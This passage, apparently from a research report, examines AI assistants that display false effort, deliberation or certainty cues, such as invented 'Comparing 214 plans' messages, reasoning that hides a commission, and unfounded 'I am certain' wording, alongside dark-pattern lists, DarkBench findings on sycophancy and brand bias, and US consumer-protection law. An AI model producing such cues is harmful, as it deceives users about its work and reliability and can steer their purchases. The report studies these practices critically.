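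With hedged wording, 50.4% of participants reported an error in the reasoning, compared with 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. These averages appear to include people who read sound reasoning, 15.5% of whom reported an error anyway, so part of the drop could be fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest for reasoning that skipped a step, which suggests that confident wording did keep participants from noticing some real errors. Participants noticed skipped steps least often, at 39.4% across all tones.

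Tone had no detectable effect on agreement with the judgment or on trust in the system. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.56 with hedged wording and 2.70 with both neutral and confident wording. The danger is that readers scrutinize the argument less without trusting the system more, which a survey about trust would miss. These results come from moral judgments about pictures and may not apply to product advice, where users may start with weaker opinions.

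*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 participants in which seeing a model's answer with its stated confidence appeared to make people substantially more confident in their own answers. If the model is overconfident, some of that error could pass to the user.

Marking uncertainty doesn't reliably fix this. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of marking it in an AI answer. Word-by-word marking increased agreement with the AI without making people better at detecting errors. Marking the answer as a whole reduced people's confidence in their own final answers. An intermediate format led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they assumed the marked answer had already been checked.

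Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analyzed 489,283 real exchanges in which a user replied to an AI answer. When the answer contained something checkable, users asked for support or disputed it only 28.7% of the time. Both reactions tended to be more common when the answer was hedged, and the link was slightly stronger for requests for support. The wording may not be the cause, because assistants may hedge more on questions where users would have challenged the answer anyway.

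Biswas and Lin also found that 31.9% of the checkable answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, while 1.33% included a web address in the text. The gap is smaller than it looks, because some products display sources separately and the saved records don't always keep them. Still, "research suggests" implies that an answer rests on evidence, and the text often gave users no address to check.

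### Trust, agreement and choices

Under consumer law, the main question is whether a misleading claim affects what people do, such as buying a plan or continuing to pay for a subscription. Many of these experiments instead measured outcomes such as trust. Cox and colleagues' expertise pane raised the score for understanding and trust, but had no detectable effect on whether people wanted to use the chatbot again. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about health information lowered trust in language models without changing people's confidence in deciding when to rely on them.

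Agreement is closer to a choice, but agreeing with an answer has no consequences for someone who doesn't act on it. The hiring experiment comes closest to the legal test because participants made decisions that affected their pay. However, the candidates were invented, and each decision was worth a few cents.

Trust can still matter to people's choices. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) describes an experiment in which doctors diagnosed synthetic patients with advice from a simulated AI and reported their trust after each case. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. The researchers measured trust but did not control it, so something else, such as a doctor's uncertainty about the cases, could explain part of the difference. A cue that raises trust could plausibly lead someone to accept a bad insurance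 recommendation in the same way, but none of these experiments asked people to buy, renew or cancel anything.

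## Which official and academic lists of dark patterns include these cues?

None of the main official lists of dark patterns has an entry for cues that falsely suggest effort, deliberation or certainty. In work on chatbots, two lists mention confident wording and one paper mentions typing dots, but none has a category for invented progress messages or staged reasoning. The gap has limited legal effect, because general bans on deception apply whether or not a practice is listed. It matters more where a law bans only the practices it lists, or where people build tests and software from a list.

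### From Brignull's list to a shared vocabulary

The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for website and app designs that trick people into purchases or sign-ups they didn't intend. His examples came from shopping and travel sites and included bait and switch, where the user sets out to do one thing and something unwanted happens instead, and confirmshaming, where the wording makes people feel ashamed to decline. His list had 12 types by 2018 and 16 in 2023.

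Brignull's definition of dark patterns, tricks that make people do things they didn't mean to do, fits false cues badly. Someone who sees a false "Comparing 214 plans" message and then buys the recommended insurance did mean to buy it, but the message misled her about the reasons for choosing that plan.

Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, measured how common dark patterns were on about 11,000 shopping sites. Their software opened product pages, added items to the cart and went to the checkout, then grouped similar pieces of text for the researchers to inspect. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those studied. This is an undercount, since the software examined only text and ignored features such as color and layout.

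The team also described how dark patterns work, using five attributes:

- **Asymmetric** designs make one choice easier than another, such as a large button for accepting cookies and a hidden one for refusing them.
- **Covert** designs conceal how they influence people, such as a decoy option that exists only to make another look attractive.
- **Deceptive** designs create false beliefs through false statements, misleading statements or omissions. An example is a "limited-time" discount that starts again when the page reloads.
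- Designs that **hide information** obscure or delay something the user needs to know, such as a fee that appears only at the end of checkout.
- **Restrictive** designs reduce the available choices, such as a site that accepts new members only through their social media accounts.

These attributes suit AI assistants better than Brignull's types do. "Comparing 214 plans" is deceptive if the system checked only 6. Displayed reasoning that omits an instruction to favor one insurer hides information and influences users covertly. "I am certain" is deceptive if answers worded that way are often wrong. None of these cues restricts anyone's choices. But the attributes are too general to lead a designer or an investigator to check for fake searches. Mathur and colleagues also linked dark patterns to six cognitive biases, such as the tendency to value scarce things more highly. The labor illusion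 was not among them, although Buell and Norton had published their experiments on it eight years earlier.

Researchers kept adding types, and *Defending Against the Dark Arts* (2023) counted 69 in eight academic works. Regulators added their own names, sometimes for patterns researchers had already described. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) tried to reconcile these lists by merging 262 entries from Brignull's site, four academic lists and five official reports into 64 types at three levels. The top level contains broad strategies, such as sneaking. The bottom level contains specific screen designs that software might detect, and the middle level connects the two. The paper's definition of a dark pattern applies whatever the designer intended, which would help with chatbots. But the types closest to these cues are claims about scarcity, popularity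 and urgency, and none of the 64 concerns how much work a system did.

### Official lists and their legal force

In September 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff report, *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*, whose appendix covers practices such as false scarcity, hidden costs and obstacles to cancellation. The closest entries to a false effort cue are false activity messages, which misreport what other shoppers are doing, and countdown timers with no real deadline. Both make false claims about things the customer can't see, as an invented search message does, but they pressure people to buy quickly rather than suggesting care. The report is not binding, unlike the federal consumer laws the FTC enforces.

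An October 2022 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, sorts dark commercial patterns into forced action, interface interference, nagging, obstruction, sneaking, social proof and urgency. Social proof includes false messages about other customers' activity, as in the FTC's list. The report doesn't bind OECD members or any company.

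India's list has legal force. The country's Central Consumer Protection Authority issued guidelines in November 2023 that prohibit platforms, advertisers and sellers from using dark patterns. An annex specifies 13:

- false urgency
- basket sneaking, or adding items without consent
- confirm shaming
- forced action
- subscription traps
- interface interference
- bait and switch
- drip pricing, or revealing charges late
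- disguised advertisements
- nagging
- trick questions
- recurring charges for software that customers may not notice
- rogue malware

The prohibition is binding, but the annex describes its own definitions and illustrations as guidance, since different facts may lead to different conclusions.

Two of the Indian entries, rogue malware and interface interference, come fairly close. Rogue malware includes fake virus warnings, in which software falsely reports what it has found to persuade people to pay for a bogus repair tool. Applying that entry to an insurance search would be a stretch. Interface interference covers designs that highlight some information and obscure the rest. *Dark Patterns in Indian Quick Commerce Apps* (2026), a study of rapid-delivery apps, gives pre-selected checkboxes and buried terms as examples. A lawyer could try to extend this entry to reasoning that conceals a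 commission, but it wasn't written for that purpose.

South Korea's rules are also binding, and narrower. Amendments to its e-commerce act took effect in February 2025 and target six practices:

- raising a subscription price, or turning a free trial into a paid plan, without fresh consent
- showing only part of the price at first
- preselecting options
- giving one option misleading prominence
- obstructing cancellation
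- repeatedly asking customers to change a choice they have already made

A false "Thinking" label fits none of these. The act also bans attracting customers with false or exaggerated claims, and that ban is more likely to apply.

### Lists written for chatbots

The Center for Democracy & Technology's report lists 37 patterns in five groups: data collection, misleading information, engagement, emotional connection and monetization. Joshi and colleagues started with hundreds of patterns from research on older technologies, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples. They concentrated on social and emotional uses.

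Three of the report's 37 entries are relevant. "Misrepresenting" covers false statements by a platform about its own product, such as a chatbot's claim that it never hallucinates (makes things up). The cue "Comparing 214 plans" would fit this entry quite well. "Hallucinations" covers false content that a chatbot presents with confidence. That includes only some misleading certainty cues, because "95% confident" can be false even when the answer is right. "Obviously Faking Capabilities" covers simulated empathy or understanding, and could perhaps extend to simulated thought. The report has no entry for delays, progress messages or displayed reasoning. It mentions progress bars only as a game-like reward that keeps people using a product.

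The team probably omitted fake effort because they drew their list from older ones that may also have omitted it. A practice's inclusion doesn't show that it is common. Joshi and colleagues include targeting users when they are vulnerable, but acknowledge having no evidence that chatbot companies do this.

*The Siren Song of LLMs* has a shorter list of 11 patterns, based on earlier academic work and 482 reported incidents involving chatbots. One pattern, "Simulated Authority", covers chatbots that adopt an expert's confident tone. Another, "Opaque Reasoning Processes", covers hidden reasoning and misleading justifications that look coherent enough to discourage scrutiny. The paper's example is a chatbot that invented academic references, but the description would also fit a reasoning panel that misstates how a system reached its answer.

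The researchers then interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29. For each pattern, participants saw one manipulative answer and one neutral answer, and said whether either felt manipulative. Twenty-nine noticed simulated authority, but only 19 noticed "Interaction Padding", meaning needlessly long answers or excessive follow-up questions. Some took the extra length for thoroughness, so length can work as an effort cue. The researchers, however, classified padding as a way to prolong use.

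The paper's overall recognition rates are inconsistent. It reports that participants recognized 310 of 374 manipulative answers (83%), but also that the average person recognized about 7.5 of the 11 patterns (68%). Both rates may be higher than they would be in everyday use, where nobody supplies a neutral answer for comparison or asks about manipulation. In 57 of the 310 cases where people recognized the manipulation, they still preferred the manipulative answer, often because it was comforting or convenient.

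Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested models instead of users. Their six categories are:

- brand bias, or favoring the developer's products
- user retention, or cultivating a sense of friendship
- sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of honesty
- anthropomorphization, or presenting the chatbot as a person
- harmful generation, or producing dangerous content
- sneaking, or changing the meaning of a text while rewriting it

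The researchers wrote example prompts designed to provoke each behavior and used language models to generate more, for a total of 660. In one, a lonely user says they "could really use a friend right now". In another, the user defends the idea that the Earth is flat. Fourteen models each answered every prompt once, producing 9,240 conversations. Three of the 14 then judged all the answers, including their own. On brand bias, the Gemini judge was more lenient toward Gemini models than the other two judges were.

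On average, the judges found a dark pattern in 48% of conversations. The rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The prompts were also designed to elicit bad behavior, so the 48% average is not an estimate of how often ordinary conversations are manipulative.

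The judges' scoring was also more reliable for some patterns than for others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human reviewers and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored at least 0.90 for harmful generation but only 0.42 to 0.56 for sneaking, which was the most common pattern and among those they scored least reliably. The abstract describes some models as "explicitly designed" to favor their developers' products, but outputs alone can't establish that the developers intended this.

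DarkBench has no category for effort, deliberation or certainty cues, and its method could not have detected most of them. The researchers sent prompts directly to models, so there were no progress messages or reasoning panels to judge. A judge who saw the full product still couldn't tell from the message "Searching flights" whether a search took place. Certainty cues would be easier to add, because researchers can check calibration without seeing the interface.

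The only direct mention of an effort cue is in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, a short position paper by Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026). They borrow the term "banal deception" from media scholar Simone Natale, who uses it for deception that is part of a technology's ordinary operation and depends partly on users' willingness to go along with it. They give "typing dots" and empathetic phrasing as examples of humanlike cues that discourage reflection.

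Narwane and colleagues report no experiment on typing dots, which they treat as imitations of a person, not as claims about work. They also admit it is hard to say where assistance ends and deception begins when both use the same features. For typing dots, a fairly simple test is whether the system was generating a reply while they moved. The paper recommends that auditors follow interactions over time instead of relying on screenshots. That would help reveal growing dependence on a chatbot, but a fake search can look the same the hundredth time as the first.

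### How the lists compare

In this table, "named" means the work mentions that kind of cue, and "implied" means a broader category could cover a false cue of that kind. The ratings aren't based on each work's general definition of a dark pattern, which might cover almost any deception.

| List or paper | Effort | Deliberation | Certainty | Nearest category or example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brignull | Absent | Absent | Absent | Bait and switch |
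| Mathur and colleagues | Implied | Implied | Implied | The "deceptive" attribute |
| Gray and colleagues | Absent | Absent | Absent | Scarcity and urgency claims |
| FTC staff report | Absent | Absent | Absent | False activity messages |
| OECD report | Absent | Absent | Absent | Social proof |
| Indian guidelines | Absent | Absent | Absent | Rogue malware |
| South Korean act (six practices) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Misleading prominence |
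| Joshi and colleagues | Implied | Implied | Named | Misrepresenting; Hallucinations |
| *The Siren Song of LLMs* | Absent | Implied | Named | Opaque Reasoning Processes; Simulated Authority |
| Kran and colleagues | Absent | Absent | Absent | Anthropomorphization |
| Narwane and colleagues | Named | Absent | Absent | Typing dots |

The official lists have this gap mainly because regulators wrote them to deal with purchases, consent and cancellation, where people were complaining and the agencies had powers. Gray and colleagues note that Britain's competition authority focused on online shopping and the European Data Protection Board on how social media sites handle personal data. Tricks in these areas usually affect a visible choice, such as whether to accept tracking or keep a subscription. A false cue changes what someone believes about the quality of the advice, and the resulting choice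 may come later or on another site.

Fake progress bars were already publicly known when most of these lists appeared, since journalists had exposed the TurboTax animation by 2017. Perhaps the lists' compilers considered such displays harmless reassurance. That view is harder to defend for an assistant that earns a commission on its advice than for a tax program's animation.

### What a list adds in law

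A deceptive practice is rarely legal just because it is missing from a list of dark patterns. In the United States, the FTC can challenge a message that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choices, even if its staff have never named the practice. India and South Korea also have broader rules against misleading or unfair practices. Legal scholars often don't use the lists either. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024), a systematic review, found that half of the papers it covered did not engage with the classifications.

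Listing a dark pattern makes enforcement easier. A company can't easily claim ignorance of a practice that a regulator has described in print, and an investigator knows what to look for. A blacklist helps most because it bans a practice in all circumstances, so nobody has to prove that it influenced a customer. The proposed EU blacklist would ban ten patterns in this way. A false cue that isn't on a blacklist can still be illegal, but the regulator has to prove more.

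Academic lists of dark patterns don't transfer neatly into law. *Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023) argues that most classifications describe techniques, such as fake countdown timers, and are poorly suited to EU consumer law. It proposes grouping dark patterns by how they violate a person's autonomy. This is a good objection for AI assistants, because the same display can be honest or dishonest. A ban on typing dots would apply even to systems that really are writing a reply. An entry for false claims about the work behind an answer would exclude those systems and also cover false progress messages and invented counts.

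Omissions from these lists probably have more effect outside court. According to Gray and colleagues, laws had begun to prohibit dark patterns in broad terms, but enforcement cases had not yet established which designs were illegal. Product teams may rely on the published lists instead, and a team that checked its assistant against India's 13 patterns would find nothing about a fake search.

Detection software can have the same gap. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that monitors conversations for five of the six DarkBench categories. In an experiment with 150 people, one version that gave immediate warnings without asking for a written response reduced how often participants followed manipulative recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. The tool has no category for invented work, so it isn't designed to flag "Comparing 214 plans".

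## Would US law on unfair and deceptive practices reach them?

US law already covers many false cues. Displaying "Comparing 214 plans" would be a fairly easy case of deception if the assistant checked only 6. Confident wording and displayed reasoning could also be deceptive, but the government would need more evidence of what users understood and whether it mattered to them. A pause alone would rarely be enough to prove deception. The law is weaker on remedies because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offense and has no quick way to recover customers' money.

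The main federal provision, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act (*Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45*, 2018), prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Sayyed (2026), commenting for the think tank TechFreedom, agrees with the FTC that AI products are not exempt.

The FTC can't use Section 5 against banks, federal credit unions or airlines, which have other regulators. Insurance is partly exempt because another federal law, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, leaves much of its regulation to the states. But the FTC has still sued companies over deceptive marketing of health plans, so the invented insurance assistant probably wouldn't be exempt.

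### The test for deception

In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out three elements:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
2. The consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product.

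The American Bar Association's *Deceptive and Unfair Practices* calls this the modern view of deception. The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), open for comment until July 31, 2026, covers how the ban on deception applies to companies that market AI.

A representation can be express or implied. The label on Listerine mouthwash once put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a mention of colds and sore throats. The FTC found that, together, the phrases implied that Listerine could prevent or cure colds. The agency judges the net impression of the whole display, including its images, and has taken the same approach to the format of advertisements (FTC, 2016). A progress animation can therefore contribute to a misleading claim even if every word beside it is true.

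Leaving out a fact counts as deception when it makes the rest of what a company presents misleading. A dealer who sells a nearly new car at close to list price without mentioning that it was a rental may deceive buyers who assume it has hardly been driven. But companies don't have to volunteer every fact a customer might like to know.

A practice is deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, though the FTC gives no percentage. The agency won't act on outlandish misunderstandings, and its example is the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

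The FTC can find a claim material without proof that anyone bought something because of it. It presumes that express claims are material, along with many claims about health, safety, cost or how well a product works, though a company can rebut the presumption with evidence. A claim can also be material if it affects conduct other than buying. The FTC challenged Volkswagen, for example, over inaccurate instructions for replacing an oil filter. By the same logic, a false cue could be material if it led users of a free assistant to rely on an answer without checking it.

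None of the three elements concerns intent, so a company can violate Section 5 through an honest mistake. But intent makes a case easier to prove, because if a company meant to convey an implied claim, the FTC presumes that reasonable people could understand it that way and infers that the claim was material. An internal email proposing a delay "so it looks like it's thinking" would help an investigator show that intent.

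Two further doctrines matter for certainty cues. The first is puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. A company could probably call its assistant "amazing". But the FTC rejected a puffery defense from a company that sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle", because the phrase made the company's other exaggerated claims more believable.

The other is substantiation. Under a separate policy statement, the FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before they make it. How much evidence they need depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing it and what experts consider adequate. An advertiser that says "tests prove" must have the tests. A company that makes a claim without evidence breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true, although the FTC often chooses not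 to sue then.

### The insurance assistant under the deception test

The message "Comparing 214 plans" is the strongest case. It is an express claim, so the FTC wouldn't need a survey to establish its meaning, and the server's records would show how many plans the system checked. In a fairly close precedent, Litton Industries advertised a survey of service technicians and disclosed in fine print that the survey covered only agencies Litton had authorized. The FTC found that the fine print did not correct the headline.

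The company's best reply is that the number made no difference to customers. Buell and Norton found no clear benefit from claiming a wider search, and the company could cite this to rebut the presumption of materiality. I doubt it would succeed, because that experiment was small and concerned imaginary flights, while the range of plans compared is central to the value of an insurance comparison.

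The company might also argue that its recommendation was the best of all 214 plans anyway. That wouldn't help much either, because the FTC takes consumers' preferences as given. If people want a broad search, the agency doesn't have to prove that a broad search would have served them better.

The FTC would have a fairly strong case against the words "I am certain" if the company's own records show that such answers are right only 70% of the time. The company would call the phrase an opinion. The FTC generally leaves honest opinions alone, but it treats expert opinions as statements of fact and can challenge an opinion that misrepresents its basis. It could ask what basis the company had for letting its assistant express certainty to people choosing insurance, without having to decide whether a language model can sincerely hold an opinion.

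Substantiation is useful here because the company could have measured the assistant's calibration from past recommendations. "95% confident" would be easier to challenge than "I am certain" because it suggests that someone did measure it. Both claims would be harder to challenge in a conversation about Roman history, where no plan is for sale. The substantiation policy concerns advertising, so the FTC would have to argue that the confident tone promotes the assistant itself.

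The FTC's case would be weakest on materiality. Park and colleagues found that confident wording led people to report fewer errors in an argument, but did not make them agree with it or trust the system more. The company would cite those results, and the FTC could reply that they came from moral judgments about pictures, while this phrase concerns money and health insurance. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that the agency's proposal treats AI companies' general claims about accuracy as material, which suggests the agency would take a similar view of specific ones.

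The reasoning is a weaker case if its only fault is that the system generated it after making the choice. Everything it says about premiums and cover may be true, but it falsely implies that these considerations produced the recommendation. The FTC would probably need evidence that users read the text that way. Palod and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence, because participants usually said that a justification written afterwards helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

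It is less clear that the timing would change anyone's decision. Chen, Gao and Liang found that people followed an AI's recommendations more often when they saw reasoning than when they saw none, but did not test whether people would act differently after learning that the reasoning had played no part in the AI's choice.

The case is much stronger if the commission influenced the recommendation and the reasoning doesn't mention it. The reasoning would then mislead buyers about why the assistant chose that plan, and most would probably want to know the real reason. The FTC's 2026 proposal supports this theory. Although it mainly targets hidden ideological aims, Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* describes it as covering "undisclosed ideological or other objectives", which would include earning a commission.

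The proposal has critics. After examining what major AI providers tell their customers, the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, concluded that the FTC may lack a viable case. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the draft misunderstands how companies build these systems and what "accurate" means. These objections are reasonable responses to the idea that every assistant promises objectivity, but they are weaker when an assistant displays specific, incomplete reasons for buying a particular product.

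The nine-second hold is the weakest case, because a pause contains no explicit claim. The FTC once dismissed a complaint against a seller of unmarked souvenirs in Alaska. Its staff had argued that buyers would assume Alaska Natives had made them by hand, but had no evidence of this. A case about the pause would likewise need evidence of what users infer from it. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, 18% of participants took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, which might count as a significant minority. But the delay had no detectable effect on how much participants trusted the information, so materiality would be difficult to prove.

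Silence isn't a complete defense, however. An official in another FTC case observed that an ordinary person expects a reasonable relationship between the size of a package and the quantity inside. A seller who leaves a large box half empty can violate that expectation without making a false statement. Evidence that the company added the pause to suggest careful thought would trigger the presumptions about intended claims. The FTC could also challenge the pause together with the progress message, since a nine-second wait makes a comparison of 214 plans more believable.

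### What unfairness adds

A practice can be unfair without being deceptive. Under the U.S. Code, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The agency may treat established public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for its decision.

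Suppose the four false cues lead a user to a plan that costs $400 a year more than an equally good one. Across thousands of customers, that would be a substantial injury. The user couldn't see what the server was doing. She could have compared the plans herself, but she used the assistant so that she wouldn't have to. The false count has no obvious benefit over "Checked 6 plans". The unfairness claim would probably succeed, but it adds little, because a deception claim doesn't require proof of the $400 loss. If the plan had been a good buy, the unfairness claim would probably fail for lack of injury, but the deception claim could survive.

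A bare pause is also hard to challenge as unfair. Losing nine seconds is trivial for one person, but it adds up to 2,500 hours across a million users, and the FTC has accepted since 1980 that a small harm to many people can be substantial. The FTC would still have to weigh that lost time against any benefit from the pause, such as giving people a moment to reflect.

The test is more useful when a display does harm without making a false claim. For example, a company might discover that customers who see accurate reasoning stop checking the details and buy unsuitable plans. Section 5 could apply if the losses were large and the company kept the display anyway. The FTC would also have to consider the display's benefits. In Palod and colleagues' small study, people accepted more correct answers when they could see the reasoning.

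The FTC could also use its unfairness authority to set a common standard for confidence labels. Its rule on home insulation requires sellers to test their products by a set method and disclose the result. The agency based the rule's general disclosure requirement on unfairness, because buyers could not compare products without a standard measure. Confidence labels have a similar problem, since "90% confident" can mean different things from different assistants. The same reasoning would support requiring one method of testing calibration, but the FTC would have to show that the lack of a standard is causing substantial injury.

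### Defenses a company could raise

A company can reasonably reply to a complaint about one wrong recommendation that everybody knows AI makes mistakes. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) explains that, in the FTC's view, hallucinations caused by technological limits do not themselves raise a Section 5 concern, but misrepresenting how often they happen may.

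The argument fails for "Comparing 214 plans", because users can know that assistants make mistakes without knowing how many plans this one checked. It is more plausible for "I am certain". Some users will discount the phrase, but others may conclude that this answer, unlike most, is safe to rely on.

A general disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes" below the chat box, is also a weak defense. The FTC has long held that fine print and routine disclaimers may not correct a misleading headline, and in its 2026 proposal it takes the same view of disclosures that companies bury in their terms of service. The disclaimer also doesn't contradict the false claim, since an assistant that makes mistakes could still have compared 214 plans.

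A specific correction that users are bound to see can keep a claim from being deceptive. The FTC once accepted that the text of a contest advertisement corrected a possibly misleading headline, because nobody could enter without reading the text. A court also overruled the agency's decision that no qualifying language could correct the slogan "Instant Tax Refund". A company might therefore be able to keep a "Thinking" label if it added an explanation that users noticed and understood.

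Another defense is that the model, not the company, made the statement. This defense is weak for a progress message that the company's programmers wrote. It is more appealing when the model generated "I am certain" and nobody at the company expected it. But the company chose to use an unpredictable tool to sell, and an honest mistake can still violate the law. The FTC has also held companies responsible for their sales representatives. For example, it found deception when Encyclopaedia Britannica's representatives misled people about the purpose of their first visit.

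The defense has some practical value. Without evidence that the company intended the claim or should have known it was false, the FTC may need other proof of materiality. A single strange output is also weak evidence of a "practice". Arnold & Porter point out that a business adapting another company's model could face enforcement even though it can't control many of the model's features. The business can, however, test the assistant before offering it to customers.

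### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what other people post. It bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". The protection applies to civil cases brought by the FTC as well as to private lawsuits.

Section 230 almost certainly doesn't cover "Comparing 214 plans" if the company's programmers wrote the message, because no other provider is involved. The company would have a better argument for words that a model generates, since it could say that the model recombines text written by millions of other people in response to a user's prompt. But the law's definition of a content provider includes anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, and the company's system produced the statement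 that this user should be certain about this plan, which none of those people wrote.

A business that uses someone else's model, such as an insurance website, could argue that the model's developer, such as OpenAI, is the other content provider because the words came from it. The FTC could answer that the website is partly responsible because it wrote the model's instructions. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), an appeals court denied immunity to a website that sold telephone records obtained by outside researchers, because it had solicited the orders and paid for the searches. A website that pays for a model to write recommendations is in a similar position.

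Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, though not in a ruling, that Section 230 might not protect material that AI generates. Section 230 immunity is most plausible when an assistant only quotes an insurer's page. The insurer would then be responsible for any false claim in the quotation, but the assistant's maker would still be responsible for any certainty the assistant added.

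### What the FTC can recover

The FTC can obtain orders to stop a deceptive practice, but recovering money has been harder since 2021. Scott Tucker ran payday lending businesses that the FTC accused of deceiving borrowers, and a trial court ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. As Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) summarizes, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that award, holding that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act allows injunctions but does not authorize refunds or the surrender of profits. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* notes that lower courts had generally allowed such awards until one appeals court ruled otherwise in 2019.

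Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains that the agency must now usually win an administrative order before it asks a court for refunds. The main routes to a court judgment are:

| Route | What the FTC must show | Money available |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction under Section 13(b) | A current or imminent violation | None |
| Refund suit under Section 19, after a final order | A reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent | Refunds and damages |
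| Penalty suit against a company already under an order | The company violated its own order | Civil penalties |
| Penalty suit based on an order from a contested case | The company knew that the practice was unlawful | Civil penalties |

The company's state of mind therefore matters much more to whether it must pay money than to whether it broke the law. A script that prints "Comparing 214 plans" when the system checks 6 could well meet the standard for refunds, but an overconfident phrase that nobody had tested probably wouldn't, even if it violated Section 5.

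Under the provision in the last row of the table, the FTC can use an order against one company to seek penalties from another that knowingly does the same thing. The U.S. Code excludes consent orders, however, and companies often settle. Other companies could learn from a settlement over fake search messages, but it would not expose them to penalties. Breaking an FTC rule can also lead to penalties, but the agency has no rule specifically about false signs of AI effort or certainty.

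Where penalties apply, the statute sets a maximum of $10,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments have raised to more than $50,000. If a court counted each display of a false message as a separate violation, the total could quickly exceed what the company had earned in commissions.

### State law and private suits

State consumer laws fill some of these gaps. Every state has a statute against deceptive practices, and many resemble the FTC Act. State attorneys general can often seek refunds and penalties for a first violation. California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, allows public prosecutors to seek up to $2,500 per violation without a previous order against the company.

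Many states also let consumers sue, which the FTC Act doesn't. New York's main consumer statute lets a person recover the greater of their actual losses or $50, and a court can increase the award for a willful violation. These small sums become significant in a class action. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over its logs and source code, which is perhaps the best way to learn whether a search took place.

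Private plaintiffs suing under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice. Someone who used a free assistant and bought nothing would struggle to show this, as might someone who got a good plan at a fair price. California courts also require private plaintiffs to prove that a claim such as "I am certain" is false, so it isn't enough to say that the company had no evidence for it. A company's terms of service may also require individual arbitration and prevent a class action.

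### Why dark-pattern statutes mostly concern consent

Some state statutes mention dark patterns by name, but mostly to protect consent to the use of personal data. California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The false message "Comparing 214 plans" might fit that definition. But the statute mainly provides that agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent, and it doesn't ban every dark pattern. The accompanying regulations cover matters such as making it as easy to refuse data sharing as to accept it.

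This focus follows from the purpose of privacy statutes, which is to give people choices about their data. Those choices would mean little if companies could trick people into agreeing. The legislature wasn't trying to regulate the quality of advice. Colorado's and Connecticut's privacy laws use the term in much the same way.

A false cue could still matter under these laws if it led to a request for data. Suppose the insurance assistant displays "Comparing 214 plans" and then asks for permission to share the user's medical history with insurers, saying this will complete the comparison. She might agree because she believes a thorough search is under way. California's regulators could argue that her consent was invalid. If the assistant recommended a plan without asking for any data, the regulators would have a much weaker case under these laws, and the general consumer statutes would be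 a better basis for one.

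## What have US regulators and courts done so far?

US regulators have won settlements over a fake diagnostic scan and false odds of approval, but both involved ordinary software. Their AI cases have mostly concerned companies' advertising promises. In 2026, states began suing chatbot makers, mainly over harm to children and chatbots that imitate human feelings. As far as published accounts show, none of these cases is based on an AI assistant pretending to work or deliberate.

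### A scan that ignored the computer

Office Depot, an American chain of office-supply stores, used to offer customers a free check-up for their computers. Employees installed a program called PC Health Check and ran it while the customer watched. The FTC alleged that it worked like this:

1. The program asked whether the computer had any of four problems: frequent pop-ups, slowness, virus warnings or frequent crashes.
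2. It then appeared to scan the computer. One stage carried the label "Quick Malware Scan".
3. If the customer had reported any of the four problems, the program displayed symptoms of malware (harmful software), whatever the condition of the computer.
4. A button led to recommended repairs, which could cost hundreds of dollars.

In 2012, an OfficeMax employee told managers that the program would report malware symptoms on a computer with nothing wrong with it. OfficeMax merged with Office Depot the next year, and the stores kept using the program until late 2016, when a Seattle television station reported that they were finding malware on brand-new machines. According to the FTC, Office Depot had told employees to turn at least half of the check-ups into sales.

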